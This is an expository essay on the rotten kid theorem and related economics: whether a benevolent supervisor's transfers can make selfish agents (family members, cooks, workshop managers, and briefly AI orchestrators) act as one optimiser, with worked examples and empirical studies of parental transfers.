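# Whether a benevolent supervisor can make many AI agents act as a single optimiser

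## What would it mean for many agents to act as one optimiser?

A group of agents acts as a single optimiser when its members' separate choices together match what one decision-maker with a single goal for the whole group would have chosen. Many groups have a supervisor that aims for this, such as a parent, a manager, or a program that assigns work to other programs. The supervisor may aim to benefit every subordinate, while each subordinate pursues only its own interests. Economists call a supervisor benevolent, or altruistic, if its objective rises whenever any subordinate's payoff rises.

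In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) argued that a caring head is enough to unify a family. If the head gives money to every other member, he claimed, even the selfish ones will do whatever makes the family's total income largest. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem, but as Bergstrom points out in *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (2005), it fails in models only slightly more realistic than Becker's.

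### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes consist of money or some other measurable reward, "payoff" means the same thing. A joint objective, written W, is a single function that ranks outcomes for the whole group. W may be a plain or weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, and it is often the supervisor's own objective.

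For example, two cooks, Ana and Ben, share a kitchen that a manager runs. At the end of a shift, each can clean up or leave a mess. Each starts with a payoff of 4. Cleaning lowers the payoff of the cook who does it by 2 and raises the other cook's by 3.

| Ana | Ben | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | W (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves a mess | leaves a mess | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| cleans | leaves a mess | 2 | 7 | 9 |
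| leaves a mess | cleans | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| cleans | cleans | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Ana looks only at the column with her own payoff, and Ben only at his. Only the manager's objective, in the last column, includes both cooks' payoffs. The cooks have separate, or non-interlocking, utilities, meaning neither cares how the other fares. They still affect each other, since Ana's cleaning is worth 3 to Ben whether or not she considers him.

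The first best is the outcome that one maximiser of W would choose if it controlled every action. Here the first best is for both cooks to clean, which makes W 10. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the equilibrium is for both cooks to leave a mess, because cleaning lowers each cook's own utility by 2 whatever the other does. Let *a* be the list of everyone's actions and uᵢ be agent i's utility. A first best *a\** satisfies W(*a\**) ≥ W(*a*) for every possible list *a*. An equilibrium *e* satisfies uᵢ(*e*) ≥ uᵢ(*a*) for every agent i and every list *a* that differs from *e* only in i's own action.

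Supervisors and subordinates often move in turn, and such a game can be solved backwards from the last move. Suppose that after the shift the manager can move payoff from one cook to the other, and prefers an even split of any total. The cooks can then easily predict that each will end up with half of W. If Ben leaves a mess, Ana gets half of 8 by doing the same and half of 9 by cleaning. If Ben cleans, she gets half of 9 by leaving a mess and half of 10 by cleaning. She gains half a point by cleaning either way, and so does Ben, so both clean. Bergstrom sets out Becker's argument as a game with the same two stages, in which the children's actions determine the family's income and the head then divides it. The method assumes that the subordinates foresee the last move correctly, and that the supervisor will do what suits it best at the end, whatever it may have threatened earlier.

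### Three meanings of "one optimiser"

The most literal meaning is that every agent has W as its own goal. If Ana and Ben each cared only about the last column of the table, cleaning would raise that number by 1 whatever the other did, so both would clean without a manager. But a shared goal doesn't guarantee the first best. Suppose two drivers have to meet at a depot. Both get 10 if they meet at the northern one, 6 if they meet at the southern one, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other in the south, neither can gain by going north alone, so both get 6, whereas a single optimiser controlling both lorries would send them north.

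Economists more often mean something weaker, that the agents keep their own goals but their equilibrium choices maximise W. The words "as if" usually mark this meaning. Becker wrote that one member's love leads the others to act "as if they too loved everyone". Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe the general problem as getting an agent to behave as if it were maximising the welfare of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, defines the idea exactly. Given a joint plan that maximises the expected value of the head's objective, a set of pay rules is optimal if each employee does strictly best by following the plan when they expect all the others to follow it.

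Groves's condition makes the best plan an equilibrium, but it does not rule out a second, worse one, so the agents can still settle on the worse equilibrium, as the drivers could. Their choices also match W only while whatever produces the match stays in place. Ana cleans because the manager will even out the payoffs afterwards. If the manager stops doing so, she will go back to leaving a mess, whereas she would keep cleaning if she cared about the total.

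The loosest meaning requires only that the outcome come within a stated distance of the best W. With no manager, the cooks reach 8 out of a possible 10, or 80 per cent. Such ratios can mislead because they depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table gives nobody a reason to act differently, but it changes 8 out of 10 to 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent. Jensen and Meckling instead measure distance in money. Their "residual loss" is the loss that remains after the principal has paid for monitoring and the agent has paid for guarantees of good conduct. They argue that it is generally impossible to ensure, at zero cost, that an agent makes the best decisions for its principal.

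A group can also resemble one decision-maker without scoring well on any particular W. Lancaster (1975), in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, asks whether economists can treat a household as "entirely" or "approximately" one consumer. In standard theory, a single consumer's purchases must respond to prices in certain symmetrical ways. If m household members each spend their own budget independently on n goods, the number of these symmetry restrictions on the household's purchases is generally (n − m)(n − m − 1)/2. With ten goods, there are 36 restrictions for a person living alone, 28 for a couple, 10 for a household of five and none for a household of ten. A couple choosing among many goods will therefore look much like one consumer, even if the two never consult each other.

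But a group can easily look consistent. Lancaster also considers goods that people buy for their characteristics, as they might buy foods for their nutrients. In one example with six goods and two characteristics, each of two household members efficiently buys a different pair of goods, so the household buys four. A single buyer would have got the same combined characteristics more efficiently from the other two goods.

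### Who cares about whom

Separate utilities are one end of a range. In *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) write a caring person's utility as U_a = u_a + δ_a·u_b, where u_a is what person *a* gets from their own circumstances, u_b is the same for person *b*, and the weight δ_a is how much *a* cares about *b*. They call the preferences egotistic when δ_a = 0, which is the case of separate utilities. In the kitchen, Ana would clean for Ben's sake if her weight on his payoff exceeded two thirds, because he gains 3 when she cleans and she loses 2.

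Caring about someone in this sense is different from being affected by what they do. Browning and colleagues note that one partner's smoking can lower the other's utility without any altruism between them. Caring in their sense also excludes paternalism, because someone who cares about *b* is indifferent between two bundles of goods for *b* whenever *b* is. A parent who wants a child to eat vegetables whatever the child prefers doesn't meet this condition.

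Utilities interlock when care runs in both directions, and then some odd things can happen. Suppose each person cares about the other's total utility, including the pleasure the other takes in them. The two utilities now refer to each other, and Browning and colleagues solve them to get

U_a = (u_a + δ_a·u_b) / (1 − δ_a·δ_b).

If both weights are one half, the denominator is 0.75 and nothing strange follows. If the weights are 2 and 1, the denominator is −1, and person *a* has a utility of −u_a − 2u_b. On paper, two people who love each other that much would prefer that both be worse off. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when a system of such utilities determines a definite ranking of outcomes for each person. The difficulty disappears when there is only one altruist, such as a benevolent supervisor over agents with separate utilities, because one of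 the weights is zero and the denominator is 1. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, gives this as part of the reason the one-altruist case is simpler to analyse.

### Teams: one goal, different knowledge

Economists have also studied groups whose members have no conflicting interests. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began this work, and Roy Radner developed it with him. Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Since the members need no incentive to cooperate, the theory is about who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules make the best use of what each member knows.

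Groves and Radner (1972) analyse enterprise managers who produce goods with scarce resources allocated by a resource manager, where everyone wants the highest expected total output. A simplified version shows how a team differs from a group with a benevolent supervisor. One machine can go to either of two workshops. Its yield in each workshop is independently 10 or 2, with equal odds, and only that workshop's manager knows which. If no one can send messages, the resource manager has to guess, and expected output is 6. If the managers can report what they know, the machine yields 2 only when it would do so in both workshops, which happens a quarter of the time, so expected output rises to 8. In a team the reports are honest, because everyone wants the highest total output and a lie could only lower it.

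If each workshop manager cares only about their own shop's output, a manager whose yield would be 2 does better by reporting 10, because 2 is better than nothing. Both managers therefore report 10 whatever their true yields, so the resource manager learns nothing from the reports and expected output falls back to 6. Groves describes the same problem in large firms, where a subunit's manager may benefit from sending the head false information, and finds payments that make accurate reports the manager's best choice.

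The example shows two ways a group can fall short of a single optimiser. A team that cannot communicate loses 2 through ignorance, even though its members agree about everything. The self-interested workshops can communicate but lose the same 2 through conflict of interest. A supervisor who sees only the output of 6 cannot tell which problem it has, and more communication would fix only the ignorance.

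### Families, firms and AI systems

Economists who study the family long worked on the assumption that it acts as a single optimiser. *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1996) describes the standard model, in which a family maximises one utility function, so it makes no difference which member receives the income. But the paper cites evidence that money has different effects when wives control it than when husbands do. Pollak recalls that after a British reform of the late 1970s moved child benefits "from the wallet to the purse", two-parent families shifted their spending towards women's and children's clothing.

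The question also arises for firms, on a larger scale. Arrow (1963), in *Control in Large Organizations*, defines an organisation as a group seeking to maximise an objective function, though each member also has their own objectives, and asks how it can coordinate its members. Arrow considers an organisation's boundary partly a matter of convention. Steel from a carmaker's own mill is economically the same as steel it buys from another firm, but it is transferred by order, just as engines are transferred to the assembly line. One can even treat a whole economy as a single organisation. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating the firm as a person. In their view, its "behaviour" is like a market's, because it results from many people's conflicting aims coming into balance.

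The newest case is AI systems in which one agent directs others. For example, an orchestrator is a language-model agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A good property of one agent need not carry over to several. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether corrigibility does, where a corrigible agent is one that allows humans to oversee it and intervene.

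### What a supervisor can do

Arrow divides the control of an organisation into operating rules, which specify how members should act, and enforcement rules, which are used to persuade or compel them to comply. A supervisor has several ways to control agents through these rules.

The supervisor can make transfers after the fact, as when the manager evens out the cooks' payoffs at closing time. Becker's family head works this way, and Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, stresses that the head does not commit to any incentive plan beforehand. Or the supervisor can fix payment rules in advance and stick to them. For example, the manager could announce on Monday that cooks will get a bonus of 3 each time they clean up after a shift. Groves's examples are a wage that an employee receives only for doing the assigned job, and a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's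 profit.

A supervisor can also limit its subordinates' choices. Jensen and Meckling mention budget restrictions, and the kitchen manager might keep the door locked until the stoves are clean. Finally, a supervisor can give instructions, which Arrow sorts by how much they leave open. A centralised organisation tells its members to "do this or that", while a decentralised one tells them to maximise a certain objective function and lets them work out how.

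## When is it enough that the supervisor cares?

Becker argues that, under the right conditions, transfers after the fact are the only control a family head needs.

### Becker's argument

Becker starts with a couple in which the husband cares about the wife and she cares only about herself. Suppose he earns 80, she earns 20, and he would like each to have 50 to spend. He gives her 30. If her income rose by 10 and his fell by 10, he would give her 20 instead, and each would still spend 50. As long as he gives her something and moving the money costs nothing, what each ends up with depends only on their combined income, so Becker concludes that it makes no difference to either of them who earns it.

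The husband therefore has good reason to treat the combined income as his own budget. In Becker's examples, he won't move to another city if his wife would lose more income than he would gain, and he reads in bed only if the reading is worth more to him than the sleep she loses. She may even benefit from the reading, because it makes him better off and he then gives her more than enough to make up for the lost sleep.

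Selfish members have the same motive, though this is less obvious. Becker considers a selfish member *j* who can do something that costs *j* an amount *b* and brings another member *k* an amount *c*. If *c* equals *b*, family income doesn't change, so the head shifts *b* from *k* to *j* and both end up where they began. If *c* is larger than *b*, family income rises and the head gives *j* a share of the gain, so *j* comes out ahead. Becker adds that the head needs no power over the others, because a head who could dictate what everyone consumed would choose the same division he already reaches by giving.

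### The proof

In Bergstrom's two-stage version of the argument, the family has a head, numbered 0, and *n* kids. They consume a single good, and kid i's utility is just xᵢ, the amount kid i consumes. The head's utility u(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) rises with everyone's consumption, including his own.

In the first stage, everyone chooses an action. The list of actions *a* determines each person's income mᵢ(*a*), which can depend on what the others do. The family's total income is m(*a*). In the second stage, the head picks the amounts x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that maximise u, given that they must add up to m(*a*). He then gives each kid i the difference xᵢ − mᵢ(*a*).

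The proof works backwards from the head's division of the money. At that point, the kids' actions matter to him only through the total, so he divides a given total in the same way whichever actions produced it. Kid i's final consumption is therefore a function of the total alone, xᵢ(m(*a*)). Bergstrom assumes that this function is strictly increasing, so a kid who wants only to maximise xᵢ does best by maximising m(*a*), given what the others do. The same goes for every other kid, and for the head, who can always do more with a larger total.

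Suppose the list *a\** makes the total as large as possible. Then nobody can gain by departing from it, so it is an equilibrium. It is also the head's first best, because a head who controlled every action would also maximise the total. But the kids, like the two drivers, can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium if raising the total requires two of them to change their actions at once.

### A worked example

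Suppose the head of a family earns 100, two kids earn 20 each, and the head likes to split the total equally. Kid one has the chance to do a harmful act that would gain her 10 and cost kid two 16, and a helpful act that would cost her 8 and gain kid two 20.

| Kid one's choice | Incomes (head, kid one, kid two) | Total | Gift to kid one | Gift to kid two | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
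| neither act | 100, 20, 20 | 140 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 46.67 |
| harmful act | 100, 30, 4 | 134 | 14.67 | 40.67 | 44.67 |
| helpful act | 100, 12, 40 | 152 | 38.67 | 10.67 | 50.67 |

Kid one avoids the harmful act because she would gain 10 from it but her gift would shrink by 12, leaving her 2 worse off. She chooses the helpful act because it leaves her 4 better off. The gifts work like fines and rewards, although the head has made no threat and fixed no rule in advance. He only divides the money as he likes best once he sees how much there is. This makes the incentive believable, because he would never have to punish anyone against his own wishes. Kid one remains entirely selfish and helps kid two only because she ends up with more money herself.

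The incentive can be weak, though. The helpful act adds 12 to the total, and kid one keeps only a third of that. If the head split everything equally among twelve people, kid one would keep only 1. The theorem still holds, because kids in the model care only about consumption, so even a tiny gain is enough to motivate them. In a large group, however, any small burden that the head doesn't share, such as the effort of helping, could easily outweigh that gain.

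### What the proof assumes

Assuming a single good means that the kids care only about how much they consume. Bergstrom points out that the theorem generally fails if they also care about their activities, such as how much leisure they take. It can also fail if the kids are envious enough, although Becker says that it holds however envious they are. Suppose every unit that kid two consumes bothers kid one as much as losing 1.5 units of her own would. Under an equal split, extra family income raises both kids' consumption by the same amount, so kid one would prefer the family to be poorer.

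When there is only one good, the head also can't be paternalistic about what the recipient consumes. Becker uses the term "merit goods" for particular goods that a giver wants the recipient to have, such as education. Earmarking a gift for them often changes little. If a child spends 20 per cent of their resources on merit goods, and that spending grows twice as fast as their resources, they will cut their own spending on them by 60 cents for every dollar that a parent earmarks. Becker shows that as long as the child still spends some of their own money on these goods, the earmarked gift works just like cash and the theorem still holds. If the gift is so large that the child stops, an earmarked dollar is worth less to the child than a dollar of cash, and the child may no longer want to maximise the family's total income.

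The head must also act last. If a kid can still do something after the head has handed out the gifts, the head can't adjust the gifts in response.

The head must also see everyone's income, though he doesn't need to see who did what. Suppose kid one commits the harmful act and hides the 10 she gains. The head sees incomes of 100, 20 and 4, and redistributes so that everyone has 41.33. With her hidden 10, kid one has 51.33, more than the 46.67 she would have had by behaving well. Jakiela and Ozier's *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* reports an experiment in rural Kenyan villages that randomly varied whether others could observe the returns on participants' investments. Women chose investments that concealed how much money they had started with, even though this lowered their expected earnings. The effect was largest among women with relatives at the experiment. These women faced social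 pressure to share rather than a benevolent head's gifts, but the temptation to hide income is similar.

Each kid's consumption must be what economists call a normal good for the head, meaning that he chooses more of it when the total is larger. Caring about the kids doesn't guarantee this. A head might always be glad to see a kid consume more, but prefer to spend any extra money on himself once each kid has 40. He gives to both kids, but kid one gets 40 whether the total is 134, 140 or 152, so his gifts give her no reason to avoid the harmful act or to choose the helpful one.

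The proof also assumes that the head responds only to outcomes. Many people respond to intentions as well, and might feel little warmth towards a child who helps only to get a bigger gift. In *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions*, Netzer and Schmutzler study a caring player of this kind who faces a selfish one. They show that the two treat each other unkindly in any equilibrium. In a large class of two-stage games, one player could be made materially better off without making the other materially worse off. Both players still generally do better than if neither had cared.

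### The head has to be rich enough

The most demanding assumption is that the head gives something to everyone. Suppose the head has only 10, while kid one has 60 and kid two has 20. An equal split would give each of them 30, but the head can't take money from kid one and has less than either kid, so he gives nothing. If kid one now commits the harmful act, her income rises to 70 and kid two's falls to 4. The head gives 3 to kid two, so they each have 7. Kid one keeps all 70, although the family's total has fallen from 90 to 84. She would also turn down the helpful act, since nobody would make up the 8 it costs her.

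With these incomes, the head would need an income of more than 100 before an equal split gave kid one anything. This threshold rises with family size. If one kid earned 60 and nine others earned 20 each, the head would need more than 420.

Bergstrom also requires the head to give to every kid under every feasible list of actions, including those that nobody ends up choosing. In the earlier example, the rich head has 100 and the two kids have 20 each. Suppose kid one finds a way to gain 60 that makes the head lose 70, so that incomes become 30, 80 and 20. An equal split would give everyone 43.33, but the head can't recover the money, so kid one keeps 80. She willingly gives up her gift of 26.67, since it would have brought her to only 46.67. Gifts restrain a subordinate only if no available action would make that subordinate rich enough to do without them.

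Some families have no head in Becker's sense. If everyone is selfish enough, nobody gives. Becker notes that a family can also lack a head if everyone is very altruistic, because they would all want to give and none would want to accept.

### Do parents give as the theory predicts?

The model implies that if one dollar of income moves from a kid to the parent, the parent's gift to that kid rises by exactly one dollar, however the parent likes to divide money. Kid i's gift is xᵢ(m) − mᵢ, the consumption the parent chooses for the kid minus what the kid earned. Total income m doesn't change, so the kid's consumption shouldn't either. Since the kid's own income has fallen by a dollar, the gift must rise by the same amount.

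*Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1995) tested this with data on parents and their children from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. It looked at parents who were already giving money to a child, so the condition that gifts be positive was met. It also allowed for uncertainty about future income, limits on borrowing and differences in altruism between families. When a dollar moved from child to parent, the parents' gift rose by less than 13 cents.

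A response that small would remove most of the incentive. A child who gave up a dollar so that a parent could gain one would end up 87 cents poorer, whereas in Becker's model the child would lose nothing. Even if parents passed on 13 cents of every extra dollar they received, a child who gave up one dollar would break even only if the parent gained about $7.70.

Other researchers have measured how much of a child's lost income the family replaces. Here the theory predicts less than a dollar for each dollar lost, because the loss makes the whole family poorer. If kid two in the worked example lost her entire income of 20, the total would fall to 120 and everyone would have 40. Her gift would rise by 13.33, replacing two thirds of the loss.

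Andersen, Johannesen and Sheridan (2020), in *Bailing out the Kids*, found much lower replacement rates in Denmark. They combined government registers with records from the country's largest retail bank and followed adults aged 20 to 39 as their incomes changed. They counted money from parents, siblings, grandparents and friends, and the living costs people saved by moving back in with their parents. Together these replaced about 7 per cent of an additional loss of income for people in the lowest tenth of incomes, 4 per cent in the next tenth and 1.5 per cent in the one after that. Above that level, the estimate was about 1 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

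The Danish pattern fits altruism in some respects, but not in its timing. Families helped most where money was scarcest, and in the lowest tenth the replacement rate was four times as high for children of high-income parents as for children of low-income parents. But gifts from parents jumped when a child lost a job or divorced, then returned to normal within a few months, although the lower income or higher spending lasted much longer. In Becker's model, the larger gifts would continue for as long as the child remained poorer.

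Norwegian parents appear more generous than Danish ones. In *Insuring Labor Income Shocks*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2025) matched parents with their adult children across Norway's whole population. For each dollar of income that a child lost temporarily, parents drew down 35 cents of their liquid wealth. When a loss was likely to last, they instead saved an additional 19 cents per dollar, apparently to pay for later gifts. In the study's 2023 draft, Fagereng and colleagues suggest that their estimates are higher than the Danish ones because bank transfers miss cash gifts and bills that parents pay directly, such as a child's rent. Their own method has to assume that the money leaving the parents' savings goes to the child.

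Even the Norwegian estimates fall well short of the theorem, because parents barely responded when a child's income rose. In the worked example, the head cuts kid two's gift from 26.67 to 10.67 when her income doubles, which allows him to reward kid one. Fagereng and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which altruistic parents give only when a child's income falls below some threshold. Above it, children keep whatever they earn, so they have no more reason to consider the rest of the family than kid one does when the head is poor. The evidence is also indirect, because the theorem is about incomes that children raise or lower on purpose. The researchers used shocks to the children's employers to isolate losses the children hadn't chosen, since parents may be reluctant to cover a loss caused by poor effort.

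Parents can be altruistic even if they adjust their gifts far too little to make their children's interests match the family's. Pollak describes a 2022 study by Mukherjee of elderly Americans whose pensions rose because of an error in how the government adjusted benefits for inflation. These parents gave their adult children substantially more money and received less care from them, which is hard to explain if the gifts were payment for care.

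### Do children maximise the family's income?

Economists have also brought families into the laboratory to see how the children behave, usually in a public goods game. Each player divides some money between a private account and a group account, and the experimenter increases the group account and shares it equally. If there are three players and the experimenter doubles the group account, each euro contributed earns the group 2 euros but returns only 67 cents to the contributor. A selfish player among strangers therefore contributes nothing, but a selfish child who expects a parent to even out everyone's winnings afterwards should contribute everything.

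Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004) tested Becker's theorem in an experiment with parents and children, reported in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*. Both parents and children contributed more when they played with their own family than when they played with strangers, but the children contributed too little to maximise the family's income. An earlier version of the study, summarised in *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, found that children gave less than their parents and generally contributed less as the game was repeated. If the children had only needed time to work out that contributing would pay, their contributions should have risen.

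In *Intergenerational cooperation within the household*, Molina, Ferrer and colleagues (2018) later ran a repeated public goods game with 55 families, each represented by a young person, a parent and a grandparent. The average contribution was 6.77 when relatives played together, 5.27 when each group had one member of each generation from different families, and 5.17 when the researchers formed groups at random. Across all three arrangements, the young people gave 5.05 on average, the parents 6.21 and the grandparents 5.95. The young people responded most to playing with relatives.

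These experiments show more cooperation within families than between strangers, but they test the theorem imperfectly. An ordinary public goods game has no final stage in which a parent divides the winnings, so parents can only even them out later, at home. Parents may not bother to adjust their gifts over a few euros, and a child who expects that has a selfish reason to keep some money instead of contributing it.

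## Which preferences let subordinates exploit a caring supervisor?

Most agents care about what they do as well as what they receive. They get tired, like some tasks more than others and value their free time. Bergstrom's 1989 paper gives examples in which such preferences make the rotten kid theorem fail. An act can change how much the head must give up to make someone better off, and a selfish subordinate has reason to choose acts that reduce that amount.

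### Work and leisure

*Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) recounts one of Bergstrom's examples, in which "lazy rotten kids" decide how hard to work before a parent hands out money. In a version with the two cooks, Ana and Ben, each cook chooses a fraction h of the day to work. The manager puts 1 into a pool, a full day's work by a cook adds another 1, and the manager divides the pool at the end of the day. Each cook's utility is x(1 − h), where x is the money the cook receives and 1 − h is the free time left to enjoy it. The manager maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to the cook who is worse off.

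The logarithm of x(1 − h) is log x + log(1 − h). By the time the manager acts, the work is over and only the x's can change, so the manager splits the money equally. Ana therefore ends up with

u = (1 − h_Ana)(1 + h_Ana + h_Ben) / 2.

If Ana works a little more, her utility changes at the rate −(2h_Ana + h_Ben)/2, which is never positive. So she does best by not working at all, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben.

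| Ana works | Ben works | Pool | Money each | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

A manager who controlled Ana and Ben's hours would have each of them work a quarter of the day, and both would be better off than when idle. But if Ben works, Ana gains by stopping.

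The manager can see that Ana idled but doesn't give her less, because with this manager two considerations cancel out. Ana is better off for having rested, which is a reason to favour Ben. But an extra 0.1 of money raises Ana's utility by 0.1 and Ben's by only 0.075, because he has less free time to enjoy it, which is a reason to favour Ana. Raising a cook's utility by 1 costs the manager 1/(1 − h), which is 1 for an idle cook and 1.33 for one who has worked a quarter of the day. Dijkstra calls this kind of cost the price of an agent's payoff, and Ana lowers her price by idling. In Bergstrom's terms, a selfish kid may gain from an act that shrinks the family's income if it makes her utility "cheaper" for the parent than her sibling's.

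### Frontiers that cross

Economists draw this problem with utility possibility frontiers, which show the best combinations of utilities that the supervisor can reach by dividing the money once everyone has acted. If both cooks work a quarter of the day, the frontier is the straight line u_Ana + u_Ben = 1.125. If Ana idles while Ben works, it becomes u_Ana + (4/3)u_Ben = 1.25.

The two lines cross where Ana gets 0.75 and Ben gets 0.375. If the manager gave Ana everything, she would get 1.25 after idling but only 1.125 after working, because idling leaves her the whole day to enjoy the money. If the manager gave Ben everything, he would get 0.94 if Ana had idled and 1.125 if she had worked. Idling therefore tilts the frontier in Ana's favour, and the manager then picks a point that is better for her and worse for Ben.

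### Conditional transferable utility

The theorem survives if no act can tilt the frontier. Bergstrom's name for this is conditional transferable utility. The sets of reachable utilities for different acts must fit inside one another, and their upper edges must be straight and parallel. The most general utilities that guarantee this have the form

uᵢ = A(*a*)xᵢ + Bᵢ(*a*),

where *a* is the list of everyone's acts and xᵢ is the money that agent i receives. A(*a*) is what a unit of money is worth. It can depend on the acts, but it must be the same for every agent. Bᵢ(*a*) covers whatever agent i likes or dislikes about the acts themselves, and it can differ from one agent to the next. The cooks' utilities don't fit, because a unit of money is worth 1 − h_Ana to Ana and 1 − h_Ben to Ben.

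To see why the form works, add up the utilities. The money sums to the group's income m(*a*), so the utilities sum to

F(*a*) = A(*a*)m(*a*) + ΣBᵢ(*a*).

The subordinates' acts determine how large F is, and the supervisor decides how to divide it, as Becker's family head does with family income. As long as the supervisor gives everyone more utility when F is larger, and has enough money to achieve the division it wants, each subordinate does best by making F as large as possible. Dijkstra notes that the subordinates are then playing a potential game, in which they all in effect maximise one function.

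Suppose the cooks' utility is x − 2h² instead, so that work lowers their utility by the same amount however much money they have. If Ben works a quarter of the day and Ana idles, the manager now gives Ben 0.6875 and Ana 0.5625. The extra 0.125 exactly offsets the utility Ben loses by working, so each cook has a utility of 0.5625. If Ana also works a quarter of the day, each cook's utility rises to 0.625. Both cooks therefore choose to work, as the manager would have ordered.

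Maximising F can mean accepting less income. If both cooks worked all day, the pool would reach 3, but each would receive 1.5, less than the 2 needed to compensate for the effort. Nobody in the kitchen, including the manager, wants that. The factor A can also lead the group to accept a lower income. If repairing the heating in the cooks' lodgings lowers the pool from 1 to 0.9 but makes every unit of money worth 1.2 to both cooks, F rises from 1 to 1.08, so Ana makes the repair. Becker's original claim about income is the special case in which A is 1 and every Bᵢ is zero.

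### Why the condition is necessary

Bergstrom also argues that no weaker condition on the utilities is enough to prevent exploitation. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (Gugl and Leroux, 2015) repeats the central step of the argument, which is that wherever two frontiers cross, some caring supervisor likes the crossing best of all the points on one of them, and a subordinate can exploit that supervisor.

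In the kitchen, a manager who puts a weight of 0.6 on the logarithm of Ana's utility and 0.4 on Ben's is in this position. With Ben working and Ana idle, this manager picks the crossing, where she has 0.75 and he has 0.375. If Ana worked, the manager could still give them those utilities. But raising Ben's utility would then lower Ana's by less than before, so the manager would prefer to give her 0.675 and him 0.45. Ben and the manager would be better off, but Ana, who chooses whether she works, would be worse off.

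Even if two frontiers don't cross now, a difference in shape means that changing how much income an act brings in can push one outwards until it crosses the other. So a guarantee that holds whatever income the acts bring in requires all the frontiers to have the same shape. Dijkstra points out that for any one list of acts, we can measure each agent's utility by the money it receives, which makes that frontier straight. The other frontiers must then be parallel to it.

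Bergstrom thought the condition was necessary only when money is important enough. Roughly, this means that under some list of acts, money alone could bring every agent to any utility it could reach under other acts. Dijkstra shows that this qualification is redundant, because if money were less important than this, two frontiers would cross somewhere and the theorem would fail anyway.

"Necessary" here means necessary for the theorem to hold with every caring supervisor, so a particular supervisor may do better. Suppose the manager of the earlier cooks, whose utility is x(1 − h), cares more about inequality.

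| What the manager maximises | Ana's and Ben's money if only Ben works 1/4 | Work each chooses in equilibrium | Utility each |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of the logarithms | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1/u_Ana − 1/u_Ben | 0.58 and 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| the lower of the two utilities | 0.54 and 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

The manager in the last row always makes the two utilities equal, so Ana can't do better than Ben and has no reason to try. Both cooks then work the ideal amount, even though the frontiers cross. But this manager isn't benevolent in the usual sense, because the manager gives no weight to a gain for whichever cook is ahead. Making utilities equal also takes more knowledge than making money equal, because the manager has to know how much each cook worked and what the lost free time was worth.

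A manager who cared less about inequality than the one in the top row would be easier to exploit. If the manager maximised the sum of the square roots of the utilities, idle Ana would get 0.71 and hard-working Ben 0.54.

### Allowing money to lose value

In Bergstrom's form, an agent values the hundredth unit of money as much as the first. Gugl and Leroux relax this with "almost transferable utility", which requires only that an increasing function gᵢ can rescale each agent's utility uᵢ so that Σgᵢ(uᵢ) is constant along each frontier. For example, if each of two agents has utility equal to the square root of its money, the frontier is the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = m, where m is their total money. More money makes the quarter circle larger, so the frontiers never cross.

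On a curved frontier, though, the rate at which the supervisor can trade one agent's utility for another's varies from point to point. A bigger total can change that rate as well as the amount to be shared, so it might leave one agent worse off. Gugl and Leroux therefore also require that, when raising one agent's utility means giving up more of the others', a supervisor kept equally satisfied overall must choose more utility for each of the others. Any supervisor that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions, one for each agent's utility, meets this requirement, including the manager who maximises a sum of logarithms.

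This relaxation would help if the cooks' utility were the square root of x − 2h². It doesn't help with x(1 − h), because Ana's idling then changes what money is worth to her but not what it is worth to Ben.

Demuynck and Potoms (2018) show in *Weakening Transferable Utility* that it is enough for the frontiers never to cross, provided that the parent never makes any kid worse off when the reachable set expands. Frontiers of the form u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂² = φ, with a different φ for each list of acts, never cross, although no rescaling makes them straight. But when the group's trade-off between money and shared goods is linear in money, the broadest classes of utilities that rule out crossing are again those with Bergstrom's form.

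### Contributions to a shared good

Another approach is to restrict what the subordinates do rather than their utilities. In *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection* (Cornes and Silva, 1999), each kid decides how much to pay towards a good the whole family shares. The parent then redivides the remaining money, and can take from the kids as well as give to them. If every kid pays something, the family buys the efficient amount of the shared good, for almost any preferences the kids have over money and that good.

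This is because the parent's division depends only on the total Q that the kids have spent, however they split the bill. A kid who is content with Q values one more unit of the shared good at exactly what it would cost that kid after the parent redivides the money. The parent always divides everything that is left, so these costs add up to the full price of the unit. The kids' valuations therefore add up to the price too, which is the standard test for the efficient amount of a shared good.

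Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on "Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection"*, accept this reasoning but show that the kids will almost never all pay. Each kid has a preferred total, and they all pay only if these totals are the same. With two kids, that means two equations in one unknown.

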